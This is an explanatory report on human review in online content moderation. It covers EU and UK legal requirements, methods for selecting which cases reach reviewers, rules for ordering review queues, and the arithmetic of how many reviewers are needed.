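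A ten-second review can satisfy both articles if the platform mentions the software. Neither article requires the platform to disclose how long the reviewer looked at the case or how often she agrees with the software. The user may learn only that a person made the decision with automated help, which would also be true of a thorough investigation.

A person must be involved at the next stage, when someone complains about a decision. Article 20 requires online platforms, except most small companies, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". People who reported content can also complain, for example if the platform leaves up a threat, so the procedure can correct false negatives as well as false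 positives.

If the ten-second reviewer only approves the original closures, Article 20(6) does not apply to her work, and the platform needs qualified staff to oversee the complaints. If she handles the complaints and approves 99% of the software's proposed answers, it is less clear whether her work satisfies Article 20(6). A person takes part in every decision, and "supervision" may require less than deciding each case afresh. But Article 20 also requires platforms to handle complaints diligently and to reverse a decision when the complaint gives sufficient grounds. A user's three-paragraph explanation of why her account is not a scam takes about a minute to read. A reviewer who rejects the complaint after ten seconds has almost certainly not read the explanation, and it is hard to see how that could be diligent.

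Enforcement has begun to cover complaint systems, but not yet the question of what a person must decide. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. Without that material, even a patient reviewer has little more information than the software had. The Commission's €120 million fine against X, which Sekwenz and colleagues mention, was partly about deceptive "verified" badges and did not concern human review. Very large platforms risk fines of up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover.

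Both the DSA and the GDPR apply, so a platform can comply with the first and still breach the second. A platform that closes a creator's account automatically and then gives her complaint a proper human review satisfies Article 20(6) of the DSA. It may still have broken Article 22 of the GDPR if the closure had a significant effect on her and no exception covered it.

### What oversight has to consist of

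The EU's AI Act describes human oversight in more detail than the other laws, but it hardly applies to moderation. Its oversight rule, Article 14, covers only "high-risk" AI systems. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and biometric identification, but does not list ordinary content moderation.

The Act's high-risk list includes some related software, such as certain systems that infer emotions from faces or voices. A system that infers despair from a written message is not high-risk on that ground, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data. Software that monitors and evaluates workers can also be high-risk, so the list may include a program that measures a reviewer's speed without including the program whose recommendations she approves.

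Where Article 14 applies, the company that supplies the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

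Even if account closure were a high-risk use, the reviewer's statistics would not prove a breach of Article 14. The article requires a system that makes good oversight possible. It sets no minimum time per case and does not require the reviewer to catch a particular share of errors, which is one reason critics say oversight rules give false assurance. Her employer might have more trouble with Article 26. If she works this fast because she has to clear 360 cases an hour, she arguably doesn't have the support it requires.

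Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. Two reviewers who each spend ten seconds on a match would meet the required number, but their checks are hardly separate if the second clicks "approve" just because the first did.

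These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

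## How software selects cases for review

European law requires a person to decide some cases, but platforms choose most of what their reviewers see. They use software to select these cases because a person who read posts to select them would already be reviewing them.

### Two thresholds

The usual method sets two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the upper one, keeps posts that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to the queue. Lykouris and Weng, who examined papers from 2021 and 2022 on Meta's system, say it selects posts in essentially this way. Several classifiers score each post, and the system rescales each score using past reviews, then uses the highest. Rescaling matters because a score of 0.8 from a nudity classifier may indicate a quite different chance of a violation than 0.8 from a hate speech classifier.

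Thresholds set by the cost rule work only with calibrated scores, and language models' scores can be badly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested guard models, which are language models that judge whether a chatbot's answers are harmful. It measured the average gap between a model's confidence and how often the model was right. For Llama-Guard, judging answers from ten chatbots, the gap averaged 31.7 percentage points. A model with a gap that size could be 90% confident and right less than 60% of the time. The best of three standard corrections reduced the average only to 28.6 points. The gap also ranged from 10.5 points for one chatbot's answers to 49.4 for another's, so thresholds tuned on one chatbot could be badly wrong for another. Newer guard models may be better calibrated, but a platform would need to test them to find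 out.

A platform can have reviewers count the violations in a sample of posts at each score level, then base its thresholds on those counts instead of the raw scores. This works even if the classifier is only good at ranking posts. The platform has to repeat the count whenever the policy, the model or the mix of posts changes.

Fixed thresholds also work well only when the number of posts is stable. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, 200 scored between 0.50 and 0.95. Suppose those 10,000 posts arrived in one day and reviewers can judge 200 a day. If twice as many posts arrive, 400 enter the queue and 200 are left unreviewed at the end of the day. If half as many arrive, the reviewers finish in half a day, even though about 48 violations among the posts below 0.50 are still online.

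Lykouris and Weng show that, in the worst case, a fixed rule does no better than having no reviewers, because every post might fall outside the review band. Sending every post to reviewers also fails. If a post arrives every minute and the reviewers clear one every two minutes, the queue grows by 30 posts an hour, and reviewers soon reach each post only after people have stopped viewing it.

### Disagreement between models

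Low confidence may also be a poor sign that a case is hard. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be confident about posts that human raters disagree on, such as satire, reclaimed slurs, and coded language. A platform that reviews only low-confidence posts could systematically keep such posts from its reviewers. The paper relies on a public set of rated comments, and raters from another community might disagree on different posts.

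Alternatively, software can ask several models to judge each case and send a person the ones on which the models disagree. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 171 Korean comments that were hard to judge without knowing the culture. For instance, a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators sounds violent to foreigners, but Korean annotators did not find it offensive. In Korea, the term "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who served the colonial government.

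GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first searched the web and wrote a note on each comment's cultural background. Three copies of the same model then judged the comment. If all three agreed, their decision stood. Otherwise, three graduate students from Indonesia and Germany read the comment with the same note and decided by majority vote. The copies disagreed on 28 of the 171 comments, so people had 83.6% fewer cases to decide. Three students voted on each of the 28, making 84 human judgements, about half as many as one reviewer would have made by judging all 171 comments.

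The three copies agreed on the other 143 comments. They were right on 112 and wrong on 31, and no person saw those 31 mistakes. The students got about 7 of their 28 comments wrong, so roughly 31 of the system's 38 mistakes were in cases where the software had shown no uncertainty.

Overall accuracy was 78%, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone, but most of the improvement came before any person was involved. Accuracy rose from 72% to 78% on the 143 unanimous comments, or about nine more correct decisions, and from 67% to 75% on the 28 comments the students reviewed, or about two more. However, the paper elsewhere gives GPT-4o's accuracy on those 28 as 43%, which would mean the students also added about nine correct decisions.

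Park and colleagues found that combining GPT-4o with one model from Anthropic and one from Google worked slightly worse than using three copies of GPT-4o. The mixed group agreed less often, so it would have sent more comments to people, and its unanimous verdicts were right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the three copies. The two added models were a little less accurate than GPT-4o, which may explain the difference. Mixing models is meant to make their disagreements more useful, because copies of one model share the same blind spots. A platform choosing models for this purpose has to weigh how independent they are against how accurate they are.

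The reasons models give for their verdicts may also help identify cases for review. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) compares the written justifications of several language models as well as their verdicts, and selects cases in which the models give similar reasons but reach opposite conclusions. If two models both mention that a comment uses a slur and that the speaker belongs to the group in question, but only one would remove it, the disagreement probably reflects a real dilemma rather than a misreading. On the paper's sample, this method selected contested cases better than methods that used only the verdicts. It still can't select cases that every model gets wrong in the same way.

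### Learning where people do better

Confidence and disagreement measure how hard a case is for software, not whether a person would do any better. Suppose software correctly judges 70% of sarcastic posts and 70% of posts in regional slang. Reviewers correctly judge 95% of the sarcastic posts but only 72% of the slang posts, because none of them comes from the region. Sending 100 sarcastic posts to reviewers would prevent 25 mistakes, while sending 100 slang posts would prevent two. A rule based on the software's confidence would treat the two groups alike.

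Learning to defer is a way of training software to notice the difference. Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020 published early versions. As Lykouris and Weng summarise the method, it trains a classifier, which judges posts, together with a selector, which decides whether to pass a post to a person. The training minimises the sum of

- the software's losses on the cases it keeps,
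- the reviewers' losses on the cases it defers, and
- the cost of asking the reviewers.

The classifier can be bad at recognizing sarcasm if the reviewers are good at it, because the selector learns to send sarcastic posts to the reviewers and leave posts with slang to the classifier.

The Korean test hints at such differences. Among the comments that reached the students, they did much better than GPT-4o alone on those that depended on Korean attitudes (80% right, compared with 43%) but worse on those that depended on facts about Korea (71%, compared with 91%). The first group contained only ten comments and the second only seven, so this is an illustration more than a finding.

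To train a selector by learning to defer, a platform needs cases for which it knows both the reviewer's decision and the right answer. Moderation records usually contain only the decision. If the platform treats that as the right answer, its reviewers appear to make no mistakes and the selector sends them too many cases. A panel of specialists could do blind reviews of a sample to supply the right answers, but the platform would have to repeat this as its staff changed, because a selector trained on last year's reviewers may send current reviewers slang that only their predecessors understood.

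### Keeping errors below a target

A platform may prefer to set an error rate and use as little human review as that rate allows. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called CARE, which works with any classifier and repeats four steps.

1. CARE corrects the classifier's score, using past cases in which people disagreed with it. A correction carries over to similar cases, so a few reviews of one kind of insult can improve the scores of related insults.
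2. It calculates how confident the corrected classifier must be for the error rate of the whole system, people included, to stay below the target.
3. If the classifier is confident enough, its decision stands. Otherwise a person decides.
4. The person's decision goes back into the first two steps.

The researchers tested CARE on 7,054 texts that language models had written and people had labelled as hate speech or not. The classifier was Perspective, a Google tool that misclassified 20.9% of these texts when used alone. The table compares CARE with a method that also calibrates its threshold but doesn't learn from later reviews.

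| Error target | Sent to a person by CARE | Errors with CARE | Sent to a person without learning | Errors without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.2% | 1.02% | 78.6% | 0.86% |
| 3% | 27.1% | 2.64% | 64.6% | 2.58% |
| 5% | 21.5% | 3.71% | 54.0% | 4.01% |
| 10% | 13.7% | 6.03% | 35.5% | 8.48% |

With a target error rate of 5%, CARE sent 41.4% of the first 500 texts to a person and 16.8% of the last 500. With seven other classifiers, it sent between 15.6% and 30.2% of cases to people. Mean error across the eight classifiers ranged from 3.71% to 5.31%, so CARE did not always meet its target. The mathematical guarantee applies to the expected error rate, and the experiments only approximated some of the calculations behind it.

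An error target also gives limited assurance about sensitive and high-stakes cases. The error rate is an average over all cases, and it counts those that a person decided as correct. The software was wrong on about 4.7% of the texts it decided alone. The target also gives every mistake equal weight. If 1% of a platform's cases were suicide threats and the software missed them all, the overall error rate would rise by only one percentage point. A platform would need a separate, much stricter target for such cases, and enough labelled examples to check whether the software meets it.

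The guarantee also holds only if new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. That mix changes during an election or a riot, when mistakes are likely to do the most harm.

### Counting the cases already waiting

CARE selects cases for human review regardless of how busy the reviewers are, whereas BACID, a rule by Lykouris and Weng, takes the queue into account. BACID divides posts into types and gives each possible outcome a score for harm per hour online. A positive score means the post is harmful, and a negative score means it is harmless and removing it would do harm of that size.

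The software first works out the expected loss per hour from keeping a post of that type and the expected loss from removing it. It takes whichever action has the smaller loss, *r*. It then multiplies *r* by the post's lifetime *ℓ*, the time during which people will view it, to get the total loss from relying on its best guess. The post joins the queue if

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*,

where *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The weight *β* converts losses into places in the queue, and a larger *β* sends more posts to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime.

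Suppose there are two types of post, each with a lifetime of 100 hours. Type A consists of crude jokes, which are as likely to be abusive as harmless, and a mistake either way does 1 unit of harm an hour. Type B consists of posts that look like threats. One in five is a real threat and does 10 units of harm an hour while it stays up. The others are angry political speech, and removing one does 5 units of harm an hour. With two types and a lifetime of 100 hours, *β* is about 0.07.

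| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per hour if kept | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Expected loss per hour if removed | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| Smaller loss, *r* | 0.5 | 2 |
| Loss over 100 hours | 50 | 200 |
| After weighting by *β* | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| A new post joins the queue if | at most 3 of type A are waiting | at most 14 of type B are waiting |

Type B deserves review more than type A, although a two-threshold rule would review A first. Type A is borderline because its average cost is zero, which gives the software no reason to prefer removing these posts or leaving them up. Type B has an average cost of −2, so the software should clearly leave these posts up. But one time in five, that leaves a serious threat online, so the software's best guess loses four times as much on B as on A.

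When no post of a type is waiting, the next one always qualifies for review, so the rule uses spare capacity that fixed thresholds would waste. If a platform has thousands of types, however, the queue may rarely hold two posts of the same type, and counting only those would make the reviewers look idle even when they are busy. In that case, Lykouris and Weng group types that take about equally long to review and count all the waiting posts in each group.

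A rule's regret is its extra loss compared with an ideal planner who has the same number of reviewers. With fixed thresholds, worst-case regret grows in proportion to the longest post lifetime. With BACID, it grows with the square root of that lifetime, so when the longest lifetime is 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on regret is about 10 times as high instead of 100. No rule of the same general kind can improve on square-root growth. In one simulation, the number of reviewers repeatedly fell from nine to two, and BACID's regret stayed close to zero. It beat a rule that was given the expected number of posts and reviewers at each moment but ignored the actual length of the queue.

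*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) supports the same idea for language models that can pass questions to busy experts. It proves that the penalty for passing on one more question never falls as the experts' queue grows.

BACID is poorly suited to the most serious cases because it assumes that harm builds up steadily for as long as people view a post. If the type B posts had a lifetime of 10 hours instead of 100, their weighted loss would fall to 1.4, and a new one would join the queue only if no more than one was already waiting. That may be right for an insult that people soon forget, but it is wrong for a threat to attack a school tonight. Such cases need a separate rule because they have a short lifetime and do their harm whether or not anyone views the post.

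### Cases that no reviewer sees

Selection also affects what the software can learn, because it receives labels only for the cases it sends to reviewers. Researchers call this problem selective sampling. If the software sends only posts that score between 0.50 and 0.95, it gets no labels for posts that score 0.05. Posts containing a newly coined slur may keep scoring 0.05 because no reviewer ever labels them.

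Lykouris and Weng built an example in which a sensible-looking rule keeps the software from learning how harmful videos are. The rule is that reviewers always take the next post from the longer queue. Half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the software isn't given the figure for videos. Text posts have ten times the lifetime of videos, and many are already waiting when the first video arrives, so the text queue is longer. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the reviewers didn't review a single video. With no data on videos, the software estimated their average harm at zero and left them all up.

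This happened even though the rule assumed the highest loss that was still plausible for unfamiliar types of post. Meta's system, as the 2022 paper describes it, makes a similar allowance for uncertainty. Lykouris and Weng's remedy is a priority queue that holds one post. When the software can't tell whether a type of post is harmful on average, it puts one example there, and the reviewers take it next. This uses little of their time, and in the simulation the software soon learned that the videos were harmful.

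The remedy works only for cases the software marks as uncertain. It misses the confident mistakes in the Korean test, and satire that a model misreads with high confidence. Users can report some of these mistakes, but a chatbot conversation usually has no reader besides the user who could report it.

A random audit can find mistakes the software makes with high confidence, but it takes many reviews to find each one. In the earlier example, reviewers would find 65 violations in 100 posts from the middle band, but only one in 100 random posts scored below 0.50. A platform that judges its reviewers by how many violations they find will be tempted to skip the random sample. Without it, the platform cannot tell whether the violation rate among low-scoring posts has risen from 1% to a higher rate, such as 5%.

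If the platform records each post's chance of selection, it can also correct its training data. A reviewed post that had a 10% chance of selection stands for ten such posts, so it should count ten times. Zhang and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this weighting in CARE. Weighting cannot make up for posts that had no chance of selection. Under fixed thresholds, these include every post outside the review band.

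### When reviewers are wrong

CARE, like BACID, assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. The experiments with CARE used labels already in the dataset instead of decisions by human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng list imperfect reviewers as an open question.

The assumption can change which cases a platform should select. Suppose reviewers misjudge harmful and harmless posts at the same rate. The table shows how much loss per hour a review would then prevent in the example with jokes and threats, ignoring delay.

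| Reviewers' error rate | Loss prevented, type A | Loss prevented, type B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.1 | −0.4 |

With perfect reviewers, a review of B is worth four times as much as a review of A. At an error rate of 30%, the two are worth the same, and above a third, reviewing B does more harm than good because reviewers take down too much legitimate political speech. An error rate that high is plausible for difficult cases. The students in the Korean test misjudged a quarter of their cases, even with a majority vote and a note on the background. At that rate, reviewing B loses three quarters of its benefit.

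## The order in which waiting cases are reviewed

The simplest way to order a queue is first come, first served. It treats people equally when their cases are alike, and every case gets reviewed as long as reviewers keep up with new ones. It works badly when some cases are far more harmful than others. Suppose a reviewer handles ten cases an hour, and 60 reports of rude comments are waiting when somebody reports a threat to attack a school that afternoon. She reaches the threat six hours later, even though most of the rude comments could have waited until the next day.

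In a long queue, reviewing the oldest cases first also tends to prioritize those where review achieves least, because most of the audience has already seen the posts. Duplicate reports can make the queue even longer. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its review queues, and mentions that two users who reported the same post at different times created two separate entries.

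### What Meta and Ofcom put first

Meta's reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported. By Meta's own account, they often spent too long on trivial or clearly harmless posts and not long enough on the most dangerous ones. Meta now ranks cases by severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation. Meta last updated this account in November 2024, before it began to replace human reviews with language models on a large scale, so its practice may have changed since.

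Ofcom enforces the UK's Online Safety Act. Its *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) recommend that large services, and services with several kinds of risk, have a policy on which content to review first. The policy should take account of at least three factors, which are roughly the same as Meta's.

| | Meta | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How quickly people are sharing the post | Keeping down the number of UK users who encounter an illegal item |
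| Severity | How likely the post is to lead to harm, online or offline | How badly it could harm UK users, including children, and whether it may fall under one of the Act's priority offences |
| Likelihood | How likely the post is to break Meta's rules | How likely the content is to be illegal, including whether a trusted flagger, such as an expert body, has reported it |

The wording comes from a consolidated draft of June 2026, which includes amendments not in force at the time. In *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026), the online safety minister, announced that he was laying amendments to four of Ofcom's codes before Parliament on 16 November. A platform that follows the codes counts as complying with the duties they cover. It may use other methods, but must then record how they meet those duties.

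Neither Meta nor Ofcom gives weights for the three factors. A platform could review a mild insult with a million viewers before a death threat with ten, or the reverse, and in either case say that it had considered all three.

Likely violations should be reviewed first when posts stay up while they wait, because a review helps by taking down real violations. If software has already taken a post down, a reviewer can help only by finding a mistake, so doubtful cases should come first. Ofcom's draft recommends giving priority to likely false positives among images that software has matched to known child abuse material.

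### Three ranking rules

To put a queue in order, software has to turn such factors into one number per case. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, list three rules that they say platforms use. Two of the paper's four authors work at Meta, and they revised it in August 2026. The rules rank cases by

- the probability of a violation,
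- that probability times the number of views in the last period, or
- that probability times the predicted number of remaining views.

LinkedIn has deployed the first rule and Meta the second. The evidence that anyone uses the third is weaker, because Gocmen and colleagues cite only the paper on Facebook's simulator, which they say elsewhere "considered" the rule.

The rules can produce completely different orders, as these three invented posts show.

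| Post | Probability of violation | Views in the last hour | Predicted remaining views | Probability × recent views | Probability × remaining views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in a small group | 0.9 | 10 | 50 | 9 | 45 |
| Popular rumour | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| New video clip | 0.2 | 100 | 20,000 | 20 | 4,000 |

Ranking by probability puts the insult first, although hardly anybody will see it. Ranking by recent views puts the rumour first, but would move the clip up only after it had spread widely. The third rule puts the clip first because of its 20,000 predicted views. That prediction is an average and could mean a 2% chance of a million views and a 98% chance of none. In that case, 49 out of 50 reviews of such clips would prevent no further views.

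### Why it can pay to wait

Gocmen and colleagues show with a small example that both view-based rules can be wrong. In each period, one text post and one video arrive, and a reviewer can judge only one post. A text post causes 2 units of harm in each of its five periods online, or 10 in total. A video causes 3 units in its first period. After that, half of all videos lose their audience and cause no more harm, while the other half go viral and cause 6 units in each of the four remaining periods. Nobody can tell in advance which videos will go viral.

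Both rules put the new video first, because it does more harm than the text post now (3 compared with 2) and has a higher expected total. The total harm is 3 for half of all videos and 27 for the other half, an average of 15, compared with 10 for the text post. The reviewer therefore judges every new video and never gets to a text post. Each text post does its full 10 of harm, so the average harm is 10 per period.

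Now suppose she lets each new video wait for one period, during which it always causes 3 units of harm. If the video goes viral, she reviews it next and prevents the remaining 24 units. If it loses its audience, she ignores it and reviews the new text post, which prevents 10. Only half of the text posts now go unreviewed, so the average harm is 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 units per period, a fifth less than before. Under the usual rules, half of her reviews went to videos that would have caused only 3 units of harm.

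The general version of this idea resembles the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how many days she will ski has to choose each morning between renting skis and buying them. Letting a case wait is like renting, because each period adds a little harm. Reviewing it is like buying, because it takes time the reviewer could have used to prevent harm by judging something else. In the example, that preventable harm is 10, because time not spent on a video goes to a new text post.

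Gocmen and colleagues derive a ranking from this price. They prove that the gap between their full rule and the best possible one grows roughly with the square root of the size of the system. The total harm in an overloaded queue grows in proportion to size, so on a very large platform the gap hardly matters. But the full rule is difficult to compute for billions of posts, so they also propose a simpler index:

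probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, capped at a limit).

Capping the remaining cost at 10, the cost of a review, gives the right order in the example. The example's costs already include the probability of a violation, and the current period's cost is used as a proxy for recent views.

| Case | Cost this period | Remaining cost, capped at 10 | Index |
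|---|---|---|---|
| Video that has just gone viral | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| New text post | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| New video | 3 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 8 |

The software caps each possible outcome before taking the average. For the clip in the earlier table, with a cap of 10,000 views, a 2% chance of a million views counts as 2% of 10,000, or 200. The clip's index is therefore 0.2 × (100 + 200) = 60. If the rumour's 500 remaining views are fairly certain, its index is 0.5 × (1,000 + 500) = 750, so reviewers see it first. If the clip does spread widely, its index rises within an hour and it moves ahead of the rumour.

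With a cap of zero, the index is the same as the rule based on recent views. With no cap, it behaves much like the rule based on remaining views. The cap also makes prediction easier, because one extremely popular video no longer distorts the model that predicts views. A platform that already has such a model can retrain it on capped view counts.

The researchers tested the index in a simulation with the real daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos. Reviewers could judge between 1% and 20% of the videos in the queue. The index led to at least 3.6% fewer views of violating videos than either view-based rule, and it matched those rules' results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours.

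However, this test used synthetic violation probabilities. Each video got a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to its content or popularity, and that number was the chance that the simulation labelled it a violation. On a real platform, the posts that spread fastest may also be the most likely to break the rules, for instance because they are outrageous. The index still did better in further simulations with badly calibrated scores, and by a smaller margin in one with invented data on online advertisements. An ideal version given the actual future view counts did much better than the index, so better predictions might help more than a better formula. The simulation also treats every review as correct and every view of a violating post as equally bad, whether the post is spam or a call to murder.

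The last assumption is the most serious problem for high-stakes cases. Waiting to see whether a video goes viral is sensible if the first few hundred views do little damage, but not for a threat against a school, where one reader may be enough to cause harm.

### Cases without an audience

Views are a common measure of harm in moderation. Meta, YouTube and Snapchat all report some version of how often people see violating content. But when somebody writes to a friend or a chatbot that she plans to kill herself tonight, the message has no audience, so its view count is zero. Multiplying that by any probability still gives zero, so both view-based rules rank her message last, as does the capped index. Ranking by probability alone does better, but it still puts her message behind every insult with a higher score.

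Extra weight for important topics doesn't help if the formula multiplies it by views. Makhijani and colleagues tested a formula of this kind for posts about civic matters, health and Covid-19:

priority = predicted views × the largest of 1 and (weight × probability) for each topic.

With a weight of 4, a post that is 90% likely to be about health and has 1,000 predicted views gets a priority of 3,600, the same as an ordinary post with 3,600 predicted views. A private message has a priority of zero whatever the weight.

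Wrongful removals have the same problem. When the widow with the memorial page appeals, nobody can see the removed photograph. Reviewing her appeal therefore prevents no violating views, and a platform that aims to minimise them has no reason ever to do it.

The severity factor in Meta's and Ofcom's lists could correct this, but Ofcom's version covers only part of the problem. In December 2025 the government made encouraging or assisting serious self-harm a priority offence, like encouraging suicide. Platforms' prioritisation criteria now have to include it, according to Computer Weekly's *Self-harm and cyberflashing added to online safety offences list* (2026). This gives platforms a reason to quickly review a post that urges a teenager to hurt herself. The illegal content codes give them little reason to do the same for her own message about wanting to hurt herself, because that message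 is not normally illegal.

A platform could drop views from the formula and rank cases by probability times severity, counting danger to the writer as part of severity. Suppose it decides that a person in immediate danger counts as much as 10,000 views of a violating post. A private message with a 5% chance of such danger has a priority of 500, the same as the popular rumour in the table. If the platform had chosen 5,000 instead, the rumour would go first. It seems wrong for a life to depend on a conversion rate that nobody can measure, and separate queues avoid the comparison.

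### Separate queues and starvation

At Facebook in 2021, each queue held cases with similar attributes, such as the language and the suspected violation. When a reviewer became free, the system first chose a group of queues, then a queue she was qualified for, then the top case in that queue. A suicide queue in such a system can have its own ranking, which compares its cases only with each other.

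The system still has to choose between queues. Under the strictest method, reviewers empty the most important queue before taking anything from the next. This gives urgent cases the shortest possible wait, but less important cases may never be reviewed, a problem called starvation. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 cases a day, and 80 urgent and 40 routine cases arrive each day. The reviewers finish the urgent cases and half of the routine ones. If a riot raises the number of urgent cases to 100 a day, nobody reviews a routine case until the riot ends.

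A platform can prevent starvation by reserving part of its capacity for each queue. Makhijani and colleagues describe a system that gives each queue a percentage and picks the next queue at random in those proportions. With shares of 80% and 20%, the reviewers in the example would still judge about 20 routine cases a day during the riot, but about 20 urgent cases a day would go unreviewed and pile up. Reserved shares are therefore a poor way to handle emergencies, because they protect the lower-priority queue at the expense of the higher-priority one.

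The researchers compared the two methods in a simulation with 51 queues in three groups, A, B and C. The strict method took A first, then B, then C. The alternative reserved 60% of reviews for A and C together and 40% for B. They measured "review value", which can combine a post's predicted views, its severity and the time a review takes. The strict method produced more value when reviewers were scarce, and the alternative produced more when there were more of them. Adding capacity shortened the wait in group A under both methods, but more so under the strict method.

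This is weak evidence for reserved shares in general. Most of the valuable cases were in A and C, but the strict method put B ahead of C. The order A, C, B might have done just as well, but the researchers don't report testing it. They also used simulated data and withheld the actual numbers to protect company secrets.

A platform could combine methods by giving strict priority to a small queue of emergencies and dividing the remaining review time among insults, spam and appeals in fixed shares. The emergency queue would have to stay small, because if reviewers can send any worrying case there, it soon contains the same mixture of cases as the regular queue.

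### Deadlines

A deadline is another protection against starvation, because it limits how long any case may wait. Companies that run review centres call such a limit a service level agreement. One way to meet it is to let a case's priority rise while it waits. Makhijani and colleagues tested this formula for reports that need a fast response:

priority = probability of escalation + *α* × a term that grows with waiting time.

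The weight *α* determines how much waiting counts. Suppose waiting is measured in days. A new case has a 60% chance of escalation, and another case with a 10% chance has waited for a day. If *α* is 0.2, the new case goes first, with a score of 0.6 against 0.3. If *α* is 1, the older case goes first, with a score of 1.1 against 0.6. A very large *α* makes the queue practically first come, first served again. In the simulation, a larger *α* meant fewer missed deadlines but a longer wait for the cases that reviewers escalated.

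If more cases arrive than reviewers can handle, some will miss their deadlines, and the formula only determines which ones. Ofcom's draft recommends that platforms set targets for both the time and the accuracy of their decisions, balance the two, and have enough staff to meet them. It lets each platform decide how many hours to allow for a decision.

Ofcom (2026) proposes requiring platforms to take down a reported intimate image shared without consent as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 48 hours after the report. The consultation is open until 20 January 2027. A fixed limit helps a victim whose photograph is circulating among twenty classmates, because a queue ranked by views would leave her report near the bottom. The duty to act as soon as reasonably practicable is at least as important, because the 48-hour limit alone would let a platform postpone every report to the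 second day, by which time all twenty may have seen the photograph.

Even an hour may be too long to wait for review of a livestream. LBC's *Ofcom scraps plans to require platforms to have human moderators for livestreams* reports that in November 2026 Ofcom dropped a plan to require platforms to have human moderators review livestreams, because it was "uncertain" whether this would work. Ofcom kept a requirement that users be able to report imminent physical harm. Such reports could go straight into an emergency queue, but they help only if a reviewer opens them while the stream is still running.

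### Cases that expire

Some cases leave the queue without a review. In the simulation by Gocmen and colleagues, a video drops out when it stops getting views, which does no harm because a review could no longer prevent any views. When a case expires on a real platform, a post that was left up while it waited stays up permanently, and an account that the software suspended stays suspended. The person who reported the post or lost the account may never learn that nobody looked at the case.

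Platforms publish little about how many cases expire or what happens to them. Meta's cross-check programme is an exception, thanks to the Oversight Board. When ordinary users' posts expired in that programme, Meta applied the original penalty, which was probably a mistake in many cases. But leaving expired posts up would have left up the real violations too, so the better default depends on how harmful those violations were.

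A platform could instead move an expiring case to another team, or choose the default separately for each kind of case. For a possible suicide, neither default is acceptable, because doing nothing may be fatal and calling the police without a review may be harmful. Such cases should stay in the queue until a person decides them.

Expired cases can also make a queue look faster than it is. A case that nobody decides has no turnaround time, so it isn't counted in the average. Suppose reviewers decide 80 of 100 cases within an hour and the other 20 expire after four days. The platform can truthfully report an average turnaround time under an hour, even though a fifth of the people waited four days and got no decision.

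## How many reviewers are needed, and who they are

Ranking rules determine which cases wait longest, but the average wait depends on how many reviewers there are and how busy they are. A team's utilisation is the share of its available time that it spends on cases. At 80% utilisation, a fifth of the team's time is spare. Cases would wait much longer without that spare time, so the platform is not wasting a fifth of its payroll.

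### Why waiting times rise so steeply

Suppose one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, the cases arrive at random, and some take much longer to judge than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average wait before a review starts is

utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

times the length of an average review. At 80% utilisation this is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so if a review takes two minutes on average, the wait is eight minutes.

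| Utilisation | Average wait, in review lengths | Time to clear one extra hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 5 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 10 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 20 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 100 hours |

The last column shows why the wait rises so fast. At 90% utilisation, new cases take up 54 minutes of every hour, which leaves six minutes for the backlog. A burst of one extra hour's work takes ten hours to clear. At 99%, only 36 seconds of each hour are left, and another burst will probably arrive long before the first is cleared. Quiet periods don't make up for this, because a reviewer can't use an idle hour today to judge tomorrow's cases.

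A large team can work at higher utilisation than a small one without longer waits. If ten reviewers share a queue at 90% utilisation, the average wait in the same model is about two thirds of a review length, compared with nine review lengths for a single reviewer, because a case waits only when all ten are busy. Real queues also get busier and quieter with the time of day and the news, which is one reason Facebook simulated its queues instead of relying on formulas.

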